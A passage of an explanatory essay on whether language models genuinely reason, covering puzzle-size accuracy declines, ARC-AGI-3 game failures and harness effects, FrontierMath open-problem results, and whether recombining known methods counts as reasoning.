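With *p* = 99.9%, the model solves 88% of puzzles with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12, using the same method each time.

However, a constant risk of slipping doesn't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before the 50th move with 12. If each move carried the same risk, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both. Random slips also wouldn't make a model write less working. Something about the larger puzzles, perhaps just their apparent length, seems to have changed how the model tackled them.

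### What later models did with harder puzzles

The finding that accuracy falls as puzzles grow has held up. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond certain sizes. They argue that accuracy would decline gradually under genuine algorithmic reasoning, so a sudden drop suggests brittle rules of thumb. But they also use the formula for accumulating errors, under which the accuracy of a genuine algorithm with occasional slips would drop suddenly too.

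The decline in effort also appeared in a later model, though not on every kind of puzzle. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on 21 kinds of puzzle, with five puzzles at each level of difficulty. On Galaxies, the model used about 21,000 tokens per puzzle at the easy level and 5,400 at the hard level. On Keen, its use rose to 40,000 tokens per puzzle at the hard level. It solved none of the hard puzzles of either kind.

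How accuracy declines as problems get longer also depends on the model. On the logic proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 and o3 got less than 40% of the longest problems right, while Gemini 3.1's accuracy declined only gently. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly even on short problems.

The idea of a fundamental barrier has fared worse. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) gives results on three sets of hard puzzles for two groups of models, six months apart:

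| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Snowflake | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) | 68% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (October 2026) | 44% | 96% | 12% |

The April models each attempted 200 puzzles per set and the October models 50, but sampling can't explain a rise from solving no puzzles to solving all of them. Output limits still affect the results, since Claude Opus 5.5 reached its token limit without giving an answer on 14 of the 23 Sudoku puzzles it failed.

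The problem sizes at which models failed in 2025 are weak evidence of what current models can do, and a score of zero on a set of puzzles poorly predicted how models would perform half a year later. Shojaee and colleagues were right that a high score on small problems doesn't guarantee success on large ones that follow the same rules.

### Games without instructions

Unlike these puzzles, which all come with their rules, ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation that provides none. A player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what the goal is, and each new level may add something new. The foundation keeps some games hidden so that models can't memorise them (ARC Prize, 2026). The score compares the number of actions a player needs with the number people needed, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the player solved half the games.

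In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. No leading model had reached 1% by then, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of the two models' attempts and describes three common failures.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't combine its observations into a rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that turning the container and then pouring would copy a target picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, and GPT-5.5 spent its moves in one game testing whether the game was Breakout.

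The last failure is the most relevant to what a pass can show. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions using the theory that a click teleported its character. The game was about matching shapes and pushing, but the first level was simple enough for the wrong theory to work. The model kept using that theory on the second level and never recovered. It had passed a test on an unfamiliar problem with a false theory of how the problem worked, and only a further test revealed the error.

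The analysis has some weaknesses. AI tools first compared the written reasoning in the attempts with a correct strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 doesn't normally show its reasoning, so its explanations came from separate runs designed to elicit them. All of this evidence depends on written reasoning, which may leave out part of what produced a move.

A more serious objection concerns the harness, the program that passes information between the game and the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, in long games, its record of the earliest moves. We would expect a player who forgot their thoughts after each move to notice effects without combining them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised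 long histories instead of cutting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Forgetting less obviously explains why a model would mistake a new game for Breakout.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own tests of a later model support OpenAI's point. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, which by then let it carry forward notes of its choice. With a harness that preserved its private reasoning, it scored 99.9%. Astra still scored 96.7% with this second harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so memory raised the score more than extra reasoning did.

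The harness can matter even more than that. *VISTA* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 99 out of 100 on the 25 public games with a harness built around images, and that Claude Opus 5 scored 100 on every one. Harness designers can practise on the public games, so these results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems than results on hidden games. But the same model had scored 13.3% on those games, so a low score with one harness doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

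Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections that Astra's record depends on heavy prompt optimisation and on a harness that rival developers can't use. The objection about the harness matters for comparing companies, but much less for judging whether Astra can learn a new game, because the harness's memory of Astra's earlier thoughts contains no hints about the rules.

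Astra's efficiency is also evidence against blind trial and error. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. Its notes recorded the state of a game in its own shorthand, including the lengths of moving parts and the order in which it planned to change them. These look like intermediate variables, and under the standard harness the notes were Astra's main way of passing conclusions to later turns. An obvious check would be to change a length in the notes and see whether the next action changes accordingly, but judging by ARC Prize's account, nobody seems to have done this.

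That account covers Astra's notation, efficiency and tools but, unlike the spring analysis, doesn't classify the model's mistakes. So it doesn't show whether Astra has stopped drawing false analogies with familiar games or just recovers from them sooner. ARC Prize also cautions that the games, unlike much of the real world, have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

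### Problems nobody had solved

Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot. OpenAI also says, in its July post about ARC-AGI-3, that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture states that in any network of points and lines where no single line holds two parts together, one can choose a collection of loops that uses every line exactly twice.

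Independent support for these results varies. The ARC Prize Foundation ran Astra on its games itself. An editorially independent magazine backs the May result, while the statement about the cycle double cover conjecture is a company's claim about its own model. Specialists can check a mathematical proof line by line without trusting whoever produced it, and a computer can do so if someone writes the proof in a formal language.

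A correct proof is also better evidence of reasoning than a correct answer to an exam question. Someone can guess that a conjecture is true, but a proof is correct only if its steps are. The steps must therefore be on the page, although the model may have found them in a different order or by a route it didn't write down.

A famous success doesn't show how often a model succeeds. FrontierMath Erdős, which tests models on open problems, gives some idea of the rate. The fixed-budget run solved 2 of 68 problems, or about 3%. A model with this result may have a remarkable ability to solve a few open problems, but it can't solve them reliably.

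### Recall, search and recombination

A model that can only recall answers has almost no chance of solving an open problem, unless someone had already published a solution that specialists overlooked. Solving one is therefore very strong evidence against recall alone. But a model that combines known methods may be just as likely to succeed as one that reasons in some deeper way, so success may do little to distinguish between those two explanations.

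Search can make even an unreliable model look capable. If each attempt at a proof has a probability *p* of being right and a checker discards the wrong ones, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 5,000 independent attempts is over 99%. A solution found in one attempt, as in May, is harder to explain by repeated trying, though a model can also try and reject many ideas within a single long attempt. Random text would almost never contain a proof, so even a success rate of one in a thousand means that the model is very good at proposing plausible steps.

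A model that solves a hard new problem may still be unreliable on easy ones. The best models still made mistakes on Humanity's First Exam, whose questions most people find simple. Success on a new problem also doesn't show which steps took place in the network. A proof might depend on a calculation that the model did in its activations without writing it down, just as Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 left out its estimate of 92.

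Most human reasoning recombines existing methods. A mathematician usually proves a new theorem with known lemmas and techniques, and a doctor who diagnoses an unusual case applies familiar facts about the body. Sceptics sometimes object that a model which solves a new problem has only recombined methods from its training data. If recombination doesn't count as reasoning, then most of what people do in exams, and much of what they do in research, doesn't count either.

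This is a good reply, because to recombine methods correctly, a model must get from one method the result that the next one needs and carry it forward, either in its activations or in the text. For example, unless it made a lucky guess, Llama 3 8B could get from Nadia to the right release year only through Scala. Successful recombination is therefore evidence of intermediate steps rather than an alternative to them.

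The reply is weaker against a sceptic who asks whether a model can form new concepts. Kepler's successors could have combined his rules for orbits in many ways without arriving at the idea of a force that also explains falling apples. A model might be very good at combining known methods and still be unable to make that kind of advance. But exams rarely require such an advance, and a person who never makes one can still reason.
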